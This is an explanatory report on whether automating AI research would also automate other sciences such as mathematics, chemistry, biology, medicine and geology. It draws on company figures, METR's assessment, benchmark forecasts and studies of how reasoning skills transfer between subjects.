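# Whether automating AI research would automate the rest of science

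## What the question asks

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of the people who develop AI, from choosing questions to running experiments and interpreting the results. The largest AI companies are openly pursuing it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, restated its goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to publish figures on how much of its own research Claude does. Neither company claims to have an automated AI researcher in the strict sense, meaning one that could replace human staff in all the thinking and computer work of AI research.

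People who ask whether such a system would go on to automate mathematics, chemistry or medicine are usually asking three questions at once. The first is whether the same system could do the thinking in another science without anyone rebuilding it, which this report calls direct transfer. The second is whether, if it couldn't, it could build or train a specialised system that does the work. This indirect route might be open even to a system with very little knowledge of chemistry, as long as it is good at training models with much more. The third is whether discovery in the other science would actually speed up, which depends on a good deal besides thinking.

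The answers can come apart, as a drug trial shows. Suppose an AI system designs, in an afternoon, a flawless trial of a drug that may prevent heart attacks over five years of treatment. It picks the right dose, the right patients and the right statistics. For this task, direct transfer has worked perfectly. The trial still takes more than five years, because doctors have to recruit the patients, treat them and wait to see who has a heart attack. A limit of this sort, which comes from experiments that more thinking can neither replace nor hurry, is an experimental bottleneck. (A cleverer designer might find an early sign in the blood that predicts heart attacks, and so shorten the next trial. But somebody first has to establish that the sign really does predict them, and that takes years too.)

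The argument that automating AI research would transform the rest of science needs four premises:

1. AI systems take over AI research.
2. The ability reaches other sciences, directly or through specialised systems.
3. More thinking in those sciences yields more discovery, even though experiments are slow.
4. Gains in separate fields add up to faster technological progress.

Anyone who rejects premise 2 has to rule out both routes, so it is harder to reject than it may look. Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, but they are different claims, since mathematicians could prove ten times as many theorems a year without changing the price of electricity. If premise 1 is false, scientists can still use AI tools that human researchers built, but the stronger claim that automating AI research would also automate the other sciences fails.

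### What AI researchers do all day

A typical experiment in AI research starts from a hunch, such as that a model learns arithmetic better when its training data come in a certain order. Someone writes the code, trains one small model with that order and one without it on a cluster of chips, and compares their scores. The harder part is deciding whether the difference is real and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger.

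AI companies split AI research between research scientists and research engineers, though the two jobs overlap in practice. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe this split in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas should get the company's computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs to prevent crashes, look for bugs and collect data. At the time of the workshop, AI systems were most useful for engineering, especially coding.

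Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer breakdown. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI's staff list over sixty tasks of AI research in six categories and rate each from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI automates it. At 2, AI assists while a human leads the work. At 3, it collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction. At 4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

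To tell whether a new model is better than the last one, researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. CORE-Bench is a good example, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it. The benchmark gives a model the code and data behind a published paper, and the model has to rerun everything and confirm that it gets the paper's results. In 2024 AI systems managed this about 20% of the time. Fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark, meaning that scores were so near the top that it could no longer tell strong models apart. (Reproducing a paper is of course some distance from having the idea for one.)

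CORE-Bench works because a program can mark the answers. A verifier is a procedure that quickly and cheaply checks whether a proposed result is right. Proof checkers in mathematics are verifiers, and so is a script that measures whether a change to training code made a model learn faster. Verifiers also matter for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. A verifier lets developers mark enormous numbers of attempts automatically, instead of having someone read the results or trusting another AI model to judge them. Developers can also partly automate the creation of practice tasks. An employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made by hand. The share of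 work that a verifier can check varies widely between sciences.

### Where the idea came from

The best-known form of the idea that machines could design ever better machines comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He didn't have to ask whether the machine could also do chemistry, because he assumed general ability from the start and treated skill at building AI as one consequence of it.

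Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also grouped the sciences together in a 2021 blog post. He coined the term PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, to describe AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky thought PASTA might be narrower than a general, human-like intelligence and still be enough to transform the world. But PASTA covered AI research, biology and engineering together, so premise 2 was again part of the definition.

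In later forecasts, AI research is automated first and on its own. As Epoch AI describes them, *Situational Awareness* (2024) extends a trend in computing power until AI research is automated, and *AI 2027* (2025) does something similar with the length of tasks that models can complete. From there, such forecasts usually rely on a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the resulting better AI improves it further. There are practical reasons for this order. Toner and colleagues point out that staff at AI companies know their models' strengths and weaknesses, and know their own work better than any other job they might adapt a model to.

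Recent discussions treat the other sciences as a later consequence of automating AI research, if they mention them at all. Toner and colleagues consider them only as a consequence. They write that full automation of AI research, if nothing persistently held it back, could rapidly expand capabilities, "perhaps including" the ability to affect science and engineering outside AI. Good and Karnofsky did not need that "perhaps". The step from AI research to the other sciences is premise 2, and it needs an argument when only AI research is assumed to be automated.

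### How far the automation has got

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The word is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the August figure as 26%, against less than 1% in February, with more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above and none at level 5. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, has the starting point as 1% in March.)

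According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic was therefore using its own model to grade its own model, on a scale whose inventors call it subjective. If most tasks sit just under level 4, a modest improvement can move a large share of them to that level at once, which would make the rise from 1% to 26% look more dramatic than the change in anyone's daily work. The same clustering could also make the next rise large.

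OpenAI's claim came eleven days earlier. "According to our measurements", OpenAI wrote, the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that the research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, and that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser.)

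A second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), extends the figures to October and gives a better idea of what the intern can do without help. Between March and October, agents' estimated success on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Despite these fast gains, agents working alone still fail at most tasks of either length, so the definition of an intern depends heavily on the phrase "under human direction". Success also varied by type of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

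All of this is self-assessment. The closest thing to an outside check is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published on 5 November after eleven weeks of access to company data. METR studied how fast Anthropic's models are improving and why, and concluded that on well-defined tasks they are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR's overall judgement, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1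 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's faster work doesn't necessarily make the whole company faster.

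Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her reading fits METR's central estimate but not the 1.4 figure.

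All of these numbers measure research that still involves human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that progress comes mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. A company can apparently double its pace of progress while premise 1, in its strict form, remains false.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on what happens when humans do step back. The team was dissatisfied with both of the usual tests. Benchmarks cover only work that a verifier can score. Submitting AI-written papers to conferences tests open-ended work, but conference reviewing depends heavily on chance. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. So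 the team took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, gave them to AI agents, and had original authors grade the results. One question was about the "personas" that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector for when the data in a table have drifted from a model's training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for renting chips, and access to the open web.

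The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their opening hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they were poor at judging when to persist and when to start again. The personas agent had budgeted 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, based on small tests. It used its remaining 110 hours to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Both agents sent drafts to an AI reviewer that never recommended acceptance, and both responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of the money for model use unspent. A repeat of the table experiment with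 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, except that this agent used its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model of the time, and Anthropic has trained stronger ones since. Still, the way the agents failed is informative. Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, and nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents handled the engineering better than the collaborators expected, but their judgement fell short.

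How much this counts against premise 1 depends on how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research rather than work to raise well-chosen scores. As Kirgis and colleagues say, nobody outside the companies knows this share. If most of the work is raising scores, companies could automate nearly all of their research with agents that still can't tell a dead end from a setback. METR's doubling is compatible with that, since the index behind it measures tasks with answers that are easy to check. But in biology or physics, such agents would be good at improving whatever a program can score and poor at deciding what to investigate. If AI research needs that judgement too, premise 1 will take longer to come true, and the systems that finally satisfy it will be much more useful to the other sciences.

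## Why some fields are easier to automate than others

Familiarity isn't the only reason for AI companies to automate their own research first. The work also happens to suit automation. Six properties make research in a field easier to automate:

1. Its objects are digital. An agent can open, edit and copy a program, whereas a biologist has to grow the cells first.
2. A trial is quick and cheap, so researchers can afford thousands of failures.
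3. A machine can score the result, which is to say that the field has verifiers.
4. Records of the work exist to train on, ideally including the attempts that failed.
5. Mistakes do little harm, and nobody needs a permit before starting a trial.
6. AI developers have a motive to automate it, such as a large market or a gain for their own work.

Reinforcement learning depends on both quick trials and machine scoring, so having both is far more useful than having only one. A five-year trial of a heart drug produces a very clear score (the number of heart attacks in each group), but only one such score in five years. Good records are also rarer than the volume of published science suggests. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, points out that mathematicians publish their proofs but leave out the errors and false starts. It also quotes a complaint from the US National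 Academies that life-science data, apart from genetic sequences and molecular structures, are fragmented and seldom fit for training models.

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and specialists would dispute some of them.

| Field | Digital objects | Quick, cheap trials | Machine scoring | Records to train on | Low stakes | Motive for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Yes: code, data and models | Partly: small runs take hours, the largest take months | Partly: programs can score a model but not a research question | Yes: public code and papers, plus each company's own logs | Partly: a bad run can waste a fortune in chip time | Yes: it speeds up their own product |
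| Pure mathematics | Yes: definitions and proofs | Yes: an attempt costs only computing time | Partly: proof checkers can't tell an important theorem from a dull one | Partly: many proofs, few false starts | Yes: a wrong proof hurts nobody | Partly: prestige and practice at reasoning, but few customers |
| Computational chemistry | Yes: simulated molecules | Partly: a calculation takes minutes to weeks | Partly: software scores the simulation, but only a laboratory can confirm it | Partly: large databases, few failed reactions | Yes: nothing leaves the computer | Yes: drugs and materials |
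| Laboratory biology | No: cells, tissues and animals | No: days to months | Partly: instruments give readings, but living samples vary | Partly: rich on sequences and structures, thin elsewhere | Partly: biosafety and animal-welfare rules apply | Yes: drugs |
| Clinical medicine | No: patients | No: often years | Partly: outcomes are countable but arrive late | Partly: many records, under strict privacy rules | No: errors injure people, and trials need approval | Yes: a huge market, though with legal liability |
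| Ecology | No: wild populations and habitats | No: often a season or more | No: ecosystems rarely allow a clean test | Partly: good satellite data, short and scattered field records | Partly: fieldwork can disturb a site and often needs a permit | No: few paying customers |
| Economics | Yes: mostly data and code | Partly: an analysis takes minutes, a policy experiment takes years | No: no program can reliably tell causes from correlations | Partly: public statistics and papers, but much confidential data | Partly: a wrong analysis is harmless until someone acts on it | Partly: finance and government |

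Pure mathematics is about as well suited to automation as AI research, and its work can be done faster and with less risk of harm. But unlike AI research, it has no group of very rich companies that would gain immediately from its automation.

Tasks within a field differ in the properties that make them easier to automate, so a single rating per field hides these differences. In molecular biology, Epoch AI rates the prediction of molecules and their interactions separately from desk research, such as searching the literature. Epoch AI expects a shortage of data to hold back prediction, because the data have to come from experiments. Desk research can draw on a large published literature. Yet prediction has been more successful so far, because biologists happened to have already collected good data on protein structure.

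### What existing research systems cover

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that try to automate whole stretches of research, offers a check on these ratings. It divides research into five stages (reading the literature, planning, experimenting, checking and writing up) and notes which stages each system covers. It also rates each field's autonomy from L0 to L4, on a separate scale from the one Epoch AI uses for single tasks. At L2, AI does substantial parts of the work while people check the results and decide what to accept. At L3, AI leads the work and people no longer routinely check each step. At L4, research would ordinarily need no people.

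No field has got past L2. Computing and the formal sciences are the furthest along. Physics, engineering, chemistry and materials science are in the upper part of L2, and the best chemistry systems are approaching L3. Biology is slightly lower, and medicine and economics are in the early to middle part. Fields therefore differ in how much work people can hand over before they check it, but the survey found none in which they can safely stop checking.

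According to the survey, only The AI Scientist and its successor fully cover all five stages, and both do machine-learning research. Systems in other fields sometimes leave out stages that aren't hard to automate. None of the nine systems for chemistry and materials or the five for biology writes up its results, although drafting a paper is one of the easier tasks for a language model. Their builders were presumably more interested in finding molecules than in producing papers.

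The survey's reasons for each field's position are more useful than the counts, especially for chemistry and economics. The survey puts chemistry well ahead of economics, even though economists already keep most of their data and code on computers and chemists have to mix real substances. Whether a machine can score the results seems to matter more than whether the work is already digital. If a robot can make a compound and an instrument can measure the yield, software can use the result to choose the next experiment, provided that somebody has fixed the range of possible experiments in advance. Economists have no instrument for telling whether a minimum wage caused a fall in employment. Their answer depends on assumptions about what else might have caused it, which experts dispute.

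Physicists can automate much of a simulation, but in experiments someone has to deal with instruments that drift out of calibration and procedures that don't carry over to another laboratory. In biology, cells and tissues vary, so a method that works in one laboratory may fail in the next. In medicine, automation has gone furthest in reviewing published evidence, because people can audit a review before it affects a patient. Climate scientists have huge archives and good simulators, but they can't run controlled experiments on the whole Earth.

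These are the survey's qualitative judgements, and some rest on very few cases. It lists only two systems for economics and the social sciences. In the literature it covers, "research" also often means machine-learning research. *NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system that takes a topic and produces a finished paper. It tests the system on 20 tasks in "seven domains", all of them branches of machine learning: language, images, combinations of media, tables, time series, graphs and audio. A language model judged how original the ideas were.

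### Where AI research itself scores badly

The largest training runs are slow and expensive. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, a run for a leading model lasted about two months, so a developer could complete perhaps six in a row in a year. Epoch AI also expected the largest models of 2030 to need 1,000 times as much computing power as those of 2025, and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. An agent that decided how to spend such a budget would have to be extremely reliable. Researchers test ideas on small models first, but some effects appear only in large ones, and studying those requires slow experiments.

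Nobody knows how to score the choice of a good question either. *AutoResearch AI* finds that even in computing, systems run experiments more reliably than they pick problems that matter, recognise meaningful gains or drop directions that aren't working. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed in similar ways. Part of the trouble is that researchers have no agreed definition of novelty to turn into a test. Evaluators instead measure how much an idea differs from earlier papers, or they ask a language model, which may mistake a polished paper for an important one. Human experts do better but are slow and often disagree. It may take years to learn whether an idea was important, and a training procedure needs a score much sooner.

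Benchmarks of AI research mostly leave out the messier parts of the work. METR's RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on a chip. Each comes with working code and a number to improve. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* warns that such tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little work in parallel, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A very high score on RE-Bench therefore wouldn't show that AI could take over AI research.

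AI research seems easy to automate largely because its experiments can be run quickly. Suppose that every training run, however small, took ten years. The objects of study would still be digital, a failed run would still hurt nobody, and a program could still score each finished model. But a team that had started in 2010 would by now have finished one run and would be waiting for the second. The field would have almost no records of what works, and no developer could train an agent on the results of thousands of attempts. Agents could still write and debug the training code, since that needs no completed run, but they would have hardly any way to learn which ideas were worth running. AI research would then look rather like clinical medicine, and mathematics or ordinary programming would seem likely to be automated first.

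If a training run took ten years, researchers would look for shortcuts. They might develop a theory that predicted the outcome of a run, and agents could help with the theory, but testing it would take another ten years. The thinking in AI research may be no easier than a biologist's. The field is first in line for automation largely because small models train quickly and tend to behave somewhat like large ones.

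Researchers disagree about how much AI research depends on large experiments. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett observe that computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter to progress, but concede that it doesn't show how easily extra thinking could replace them.

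### How much of a scientist's job is reasoning

Erdil and Barnett mainly argue against the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". They think a scientist's job requires so many different abilities that, by the time AI has them all, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

To support this, they took the O\*NET entry for medical scientists, which lists 14 tasks and scores each for importance. They asked whether someone could do each task with abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability, including coding and writing reports. They judged that six tasks met this test: standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures, teaching, writing articles, writing grant applications, conferring with health departments and others about safety standards, and advising physicians. Only one of these is among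 the five most important tasks. The task with the highest importance score is following strict safety procedures when handling toxic materials.

Weighting the tasks by importance makes little difference. The six tasks that pass the test account for 40% of the total when weighted, against 43% by simple count. The labels matter more, and Erdil and Barnett call them guesses. Some are hard to defend. Planning and directing studies of disease, studying health, and investigating what causes diseases all fail the test, although a good part of each is thinking. If those three passed, the count would rise to nine out of 14. Conferring with health departments passes, although Erdil and Barnett elsewhere list coordination with other people among the abilities that go beyond reasoning.

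For a wider view, they used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that also need complex computer use, and those that need a person to be physically present. They conclude that much of research involves using a computer with some independence or handling physical things. The article doesn't report whether people who do these jobs checked the labels. A language model's information about such work comes mainly from written descriptions, and its assessments of what language models can do are doubtful.

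Tasks that need a computer have recently become much less of an obstacle to automation. OSWorld is a benchmark of simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. The best score was 24.5% when forecasters made their predictions for 2025, and it had reached 72.6% by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. On the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, the mid-2026 models compared by R&D World (2026) score between about 79% and 85%. Adding page numbers is much simpler than running an electron microscope's software for a week, but we can no longer assume a task is safe from automation just because it involves clicking through menus.

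Robots have made less difference to research. *AutoResearch AI* describes robots that collect their own training data, reset the scene after each attempt and run standard tests, and others that mix and measure chemicals. They work best in simulators or in laboratories set up for them. People still have to judge whether a skill learned in simulation will work on real hardware.

The analysis has another limit, which better labels wouldn't remove. Erdil and Barnett ask what it would take to replace a medical scientist entirely, but direct transfer requires only that the system do the thinking. Technicians could still prepare tissue samples according to its plans. Erdil and Barnett's list is therefore weak evidence against AI systems doing the thinking in medical science, and better evidence that research would still have to wait for physical work, which affects how much AI could speed up discovery.

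### Forecasts for 2030, and how they have fared

Epoch AI's September 2025 report forecast how far AI would get by 2030 in software, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. For the benchmark forecasts, its staff fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores on a benchmark over time, running from random guessing to a perfect score. They used the curve to estimate when scores would be nearly perfect. The method works only for skills that already have a benchmark on which models have begun to improve, so the forecasts are most precise about work that a machine can score. Epoch AI lists several skills that have no such benchmark, such as building a large program from a loose description or coming up with hypotheses in biology and finding experiments to test them.

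For software, Epoch AI expected models to solve SWE-bench Verified in 2026. This benchmark contains 500 real bugs in Python programs, and many AI companies tune their models to do well on it. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. In February 2026 OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about one in six of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). These tests may help to explain why scores had not got closer to 90%, and they mean that the forecast can no longer be settled cleanly.

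RE-Bench was expected to take until 2027 to solve. A score of 1 matches human experts, and Epoch AI counted 1.5 as a full solution. By the end of 2025 the best result was 1.13, or three-quarters of the way, although on only five of the seven problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page uses METR's logs and counts each attempt as a pass or a fail. It lists a success rate of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 62% for Opus 4.5. A pass doesn't require the best achievable score, so the benchmark may be solved by this measure but not by Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also reported steady progress on CORE-Bench in 2025, and a 2026 paper about that benchmark is titled *Life After Benchmark Saturation*.

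AI models have improved at mathematics faster than Epoch AI forecast. Epoch AI thought that models might solve FrontierMath, its set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check, as early as 2027. The top score was 40.7% at the end of 2025. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier and Epoch AI had declared that tier saturated.

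Epoch AI was more cautious about original proofs. It said models had shown little improvement on tasks such as proving a substantial new theorem without human help, but called this plausible before 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how quickly that changed. In January, its author had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A few months later, after several reports of AI proving dozens of obscure theorems, she thought the prediction had failed, though on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

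Weather prediction has made progress even though nobody can experiment on next week's weather, because meteorologists have decades of records and can check their forecasts against each day's weather. By 2025, AI methods could already beat traditional ones by 10% to 30% on variables such as temperature, wind and rainfall. Epoch AI expected further progress by 2030 in estimating uncertainty, predicting rare events and using more sources of data. Rare events such as hurricanes are hard to predict partly because the records contain few of them. New sources of data depend on people paying for sensors and getting permission to install them, and a better model doesn't speed that up.

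In biology, Epoch AI expected models to solve PoseBusters, a test of predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein, within a few years, and to answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by 2030, though with wide uncertainty. It expected predicting whether any two proteins will interact to take longer, because current methods produce too many false positives. But it expected almost none of this progress to show up in approved medicines by 2030. Trials and approval typically take eight years for a new drug, so drugs approved in 2030 were probably already in development when Epoch AI made its forecast.

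## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other sciences

Suppose that AI companies succeed in building an automated AI researcher. Could a geologist hand it a geology problem and get good work back, without anyone rebuilding it? The argument that she could, which is the argument for direct transfer, has three premises:

1. Most of the thinking skills that AI researchers use are skills that other scientists use too.
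2. A system that has these skills in AI research can apply them to other material.
3. Whatever else the other science demands, the system already has it or can learn it on the job.

The premise that AI research shares skills with other sciences is easy to defend. An AI researcher reads papers, writes code, decides whether a difference is real and designs experiments that separate one explanation from another. Geologists spend much of their week doing the same things. Developers also train language models on a very wide range of text before training them for particular jobs, so a system that has never worked on a geology problem has still been trained on a lot of writing about geology. Models that score well on one benchmark also tend to score well on others, as we would expect if skills carried over.

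The way AI models have recently improved is one reason to doubt that skill at AI research will carry over to other sciences. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Daniel Paleka divides the history of AI into three phases. At first, developers trained each model on data for a specific task. From about 2019 to 2023, they trained ever larger models on broad internet text, which improved nearly every ability, including ones nobody had targeted. Since then, gains have again come from deliberate effort, through carefully sourced data and reinforcement learning on chosen tasks. Paleka expects reinforcement learning to generalise somewhat further at some point, but he thinks across-the-board gains on the old scale are less likely because the abilities still missing are more specialised and less related to one another. If he is right, a system trained to be superb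 at AI research could be barely better than its predecessor at geology.

Skill at AI research may also fail to carry over because a good scientist knows which experiments are worth running, and much of that knowledge may be specific to a field and absent from its papers. AI researchers tend to see this judgment as the hard part. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen of them distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce any number of both. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are hugely valuable, whereas models tend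 to learn what is typical of their data.

Some of this judgement is surely general. A scientist in any field should distrust a result that looks too good, try the cheap test before the expensive one and notice when a project has stalled. Other parts are specific to a field. An AI researcher learns which improvements in small models tend to vanish in large ones, which doesn't help a geologist choose where to drill. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor even at the general parts.

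Some evidence suggests that models can learn judgement within AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI systems were better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Paleka expects companies to train for this by reinforcement learning on the whole path from idea to code to result. But such training uses AI experiments to teach a model what works in AI. Each of a geologist's ideas may take a field season to test, so nobody could train a model the same way in geology.

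### Two systems in a geology department

Suppose two systems get the same scores on every test of AI research. One, the reasoner, does well because it reasons well in general. The other, the drilled system, does well because its developers trained it on many thousands of machine-learning tasks, until it had a good response to almost anything that comes up in that work. Suppose both are then given research to do in geology.

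A geologist there has been dating beds of volcanic ash in a cliff by measuring the uranium and lead in their crystals. The beds should get younger towards the top. One bed near the top comes out four million years older than the bed beneath it, and she asks both systems what to do.

The reasoner asks why older rock might lie above younger rock. The erupting ash may have picked up old crystals on its way through the crust, or a fault may have pushed old rock over young rock. In the first case, a few crystals in the sample may still be young enough to fit the sequence. If there is a fault, the neighbouring beds should be out of order too. So the reasoner suggests dating more single crystals from the samples already collected before anybody pays for another trip.

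When asked to model the ages of rock beds in a cliff, a system trained heavily on scored tasks uses the methods that earned it high scores in training. It fits a curve of age against height, tries forty variants, scores them on held-back data and delivers the best one. That curve treats a bed that doesn't fit the pattern as an outlier, so the bed hardly affects the result. The code is excellent, but if a geological fault runs through the cliff, the curve is wrong and the score doesn't reveal the error.

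(Neither system knows what the oldest member of the department knows, which is that ash from that end of the cliff is badly weathered and has given silly dates before. The reasoner would have to ask.)

A better way to compare these two systems would be to test them on geology projects that are finished but not yet published. Another AI research benchmark wouldn't separate them, because they tie on all the existing ones, and a geology exam might not either, because both have read the textbooks. Evaluators would give each system the situation as it stood at the start of a project, a list of twenty possible studies and a budget for three, then compare its choices with what turned out to be worth doing. Some of the cases should contain a number that is easy to improve but points to the wrong conclusion. Both systems would then work alongside geologists for a month, and evaluators would repeat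 the test on new projects to see how much each had learned.

Similarly, a researcher at a large technology company whom Field and colleagues interviewed would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at evaluating research ideas in an area whose papers they had not trained on.

Every leading model combines the two, because it has been trained both on a wide range of text and on many tasks that a program can score. The important question is how much training on the scored tasks improves other work, and researchers can measure that by training a model on one subject and testing it on others.

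### What training on one subject does to the others

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran an experiment of this kind. They started with a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had been trained to predict text but not yet to reason through problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding each correct answer. They trained another copy to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to the same problems. The scores are percentages.

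| Test | Raw model | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Imitation on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved a model's programming and science, while imitation damaged several other skills. Huan and colleagues saw the same contrast across more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. This is encouraging for direct transfer, because AI companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But the gain on medical questions was under three points, and part of the improvement may come from a raw model learning how to take a test. Reinforcement learning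 raised one copy's score on a planning benchmark from 10.7 to 65.4, and imitation raised another copy's score to 68.6. It seems unlikely that either copy learned that much about planning from mathematics problems.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They tested 18 publicly available models on 16 benchmarks, comparing each with the same model before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points on tasks like those in a model's training data but fell by 3.19 points on other tasks. To rule out differences in how developers had trained the 18 models, they then trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on programming, and one on subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Training on mathematics improved performance in programming, and vice versa, but neither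 improved performance much in the other subjects. Surprisingly, training on those other subjects did improve performance in mathematics and programming.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hu and colleagues only considered models whose starting versions could already converse sensibly and follow basic instructions, and some of these versions had also learned to reason step by step. The models therefore had fewer generally useful skills left to learn from reinforcement learning.

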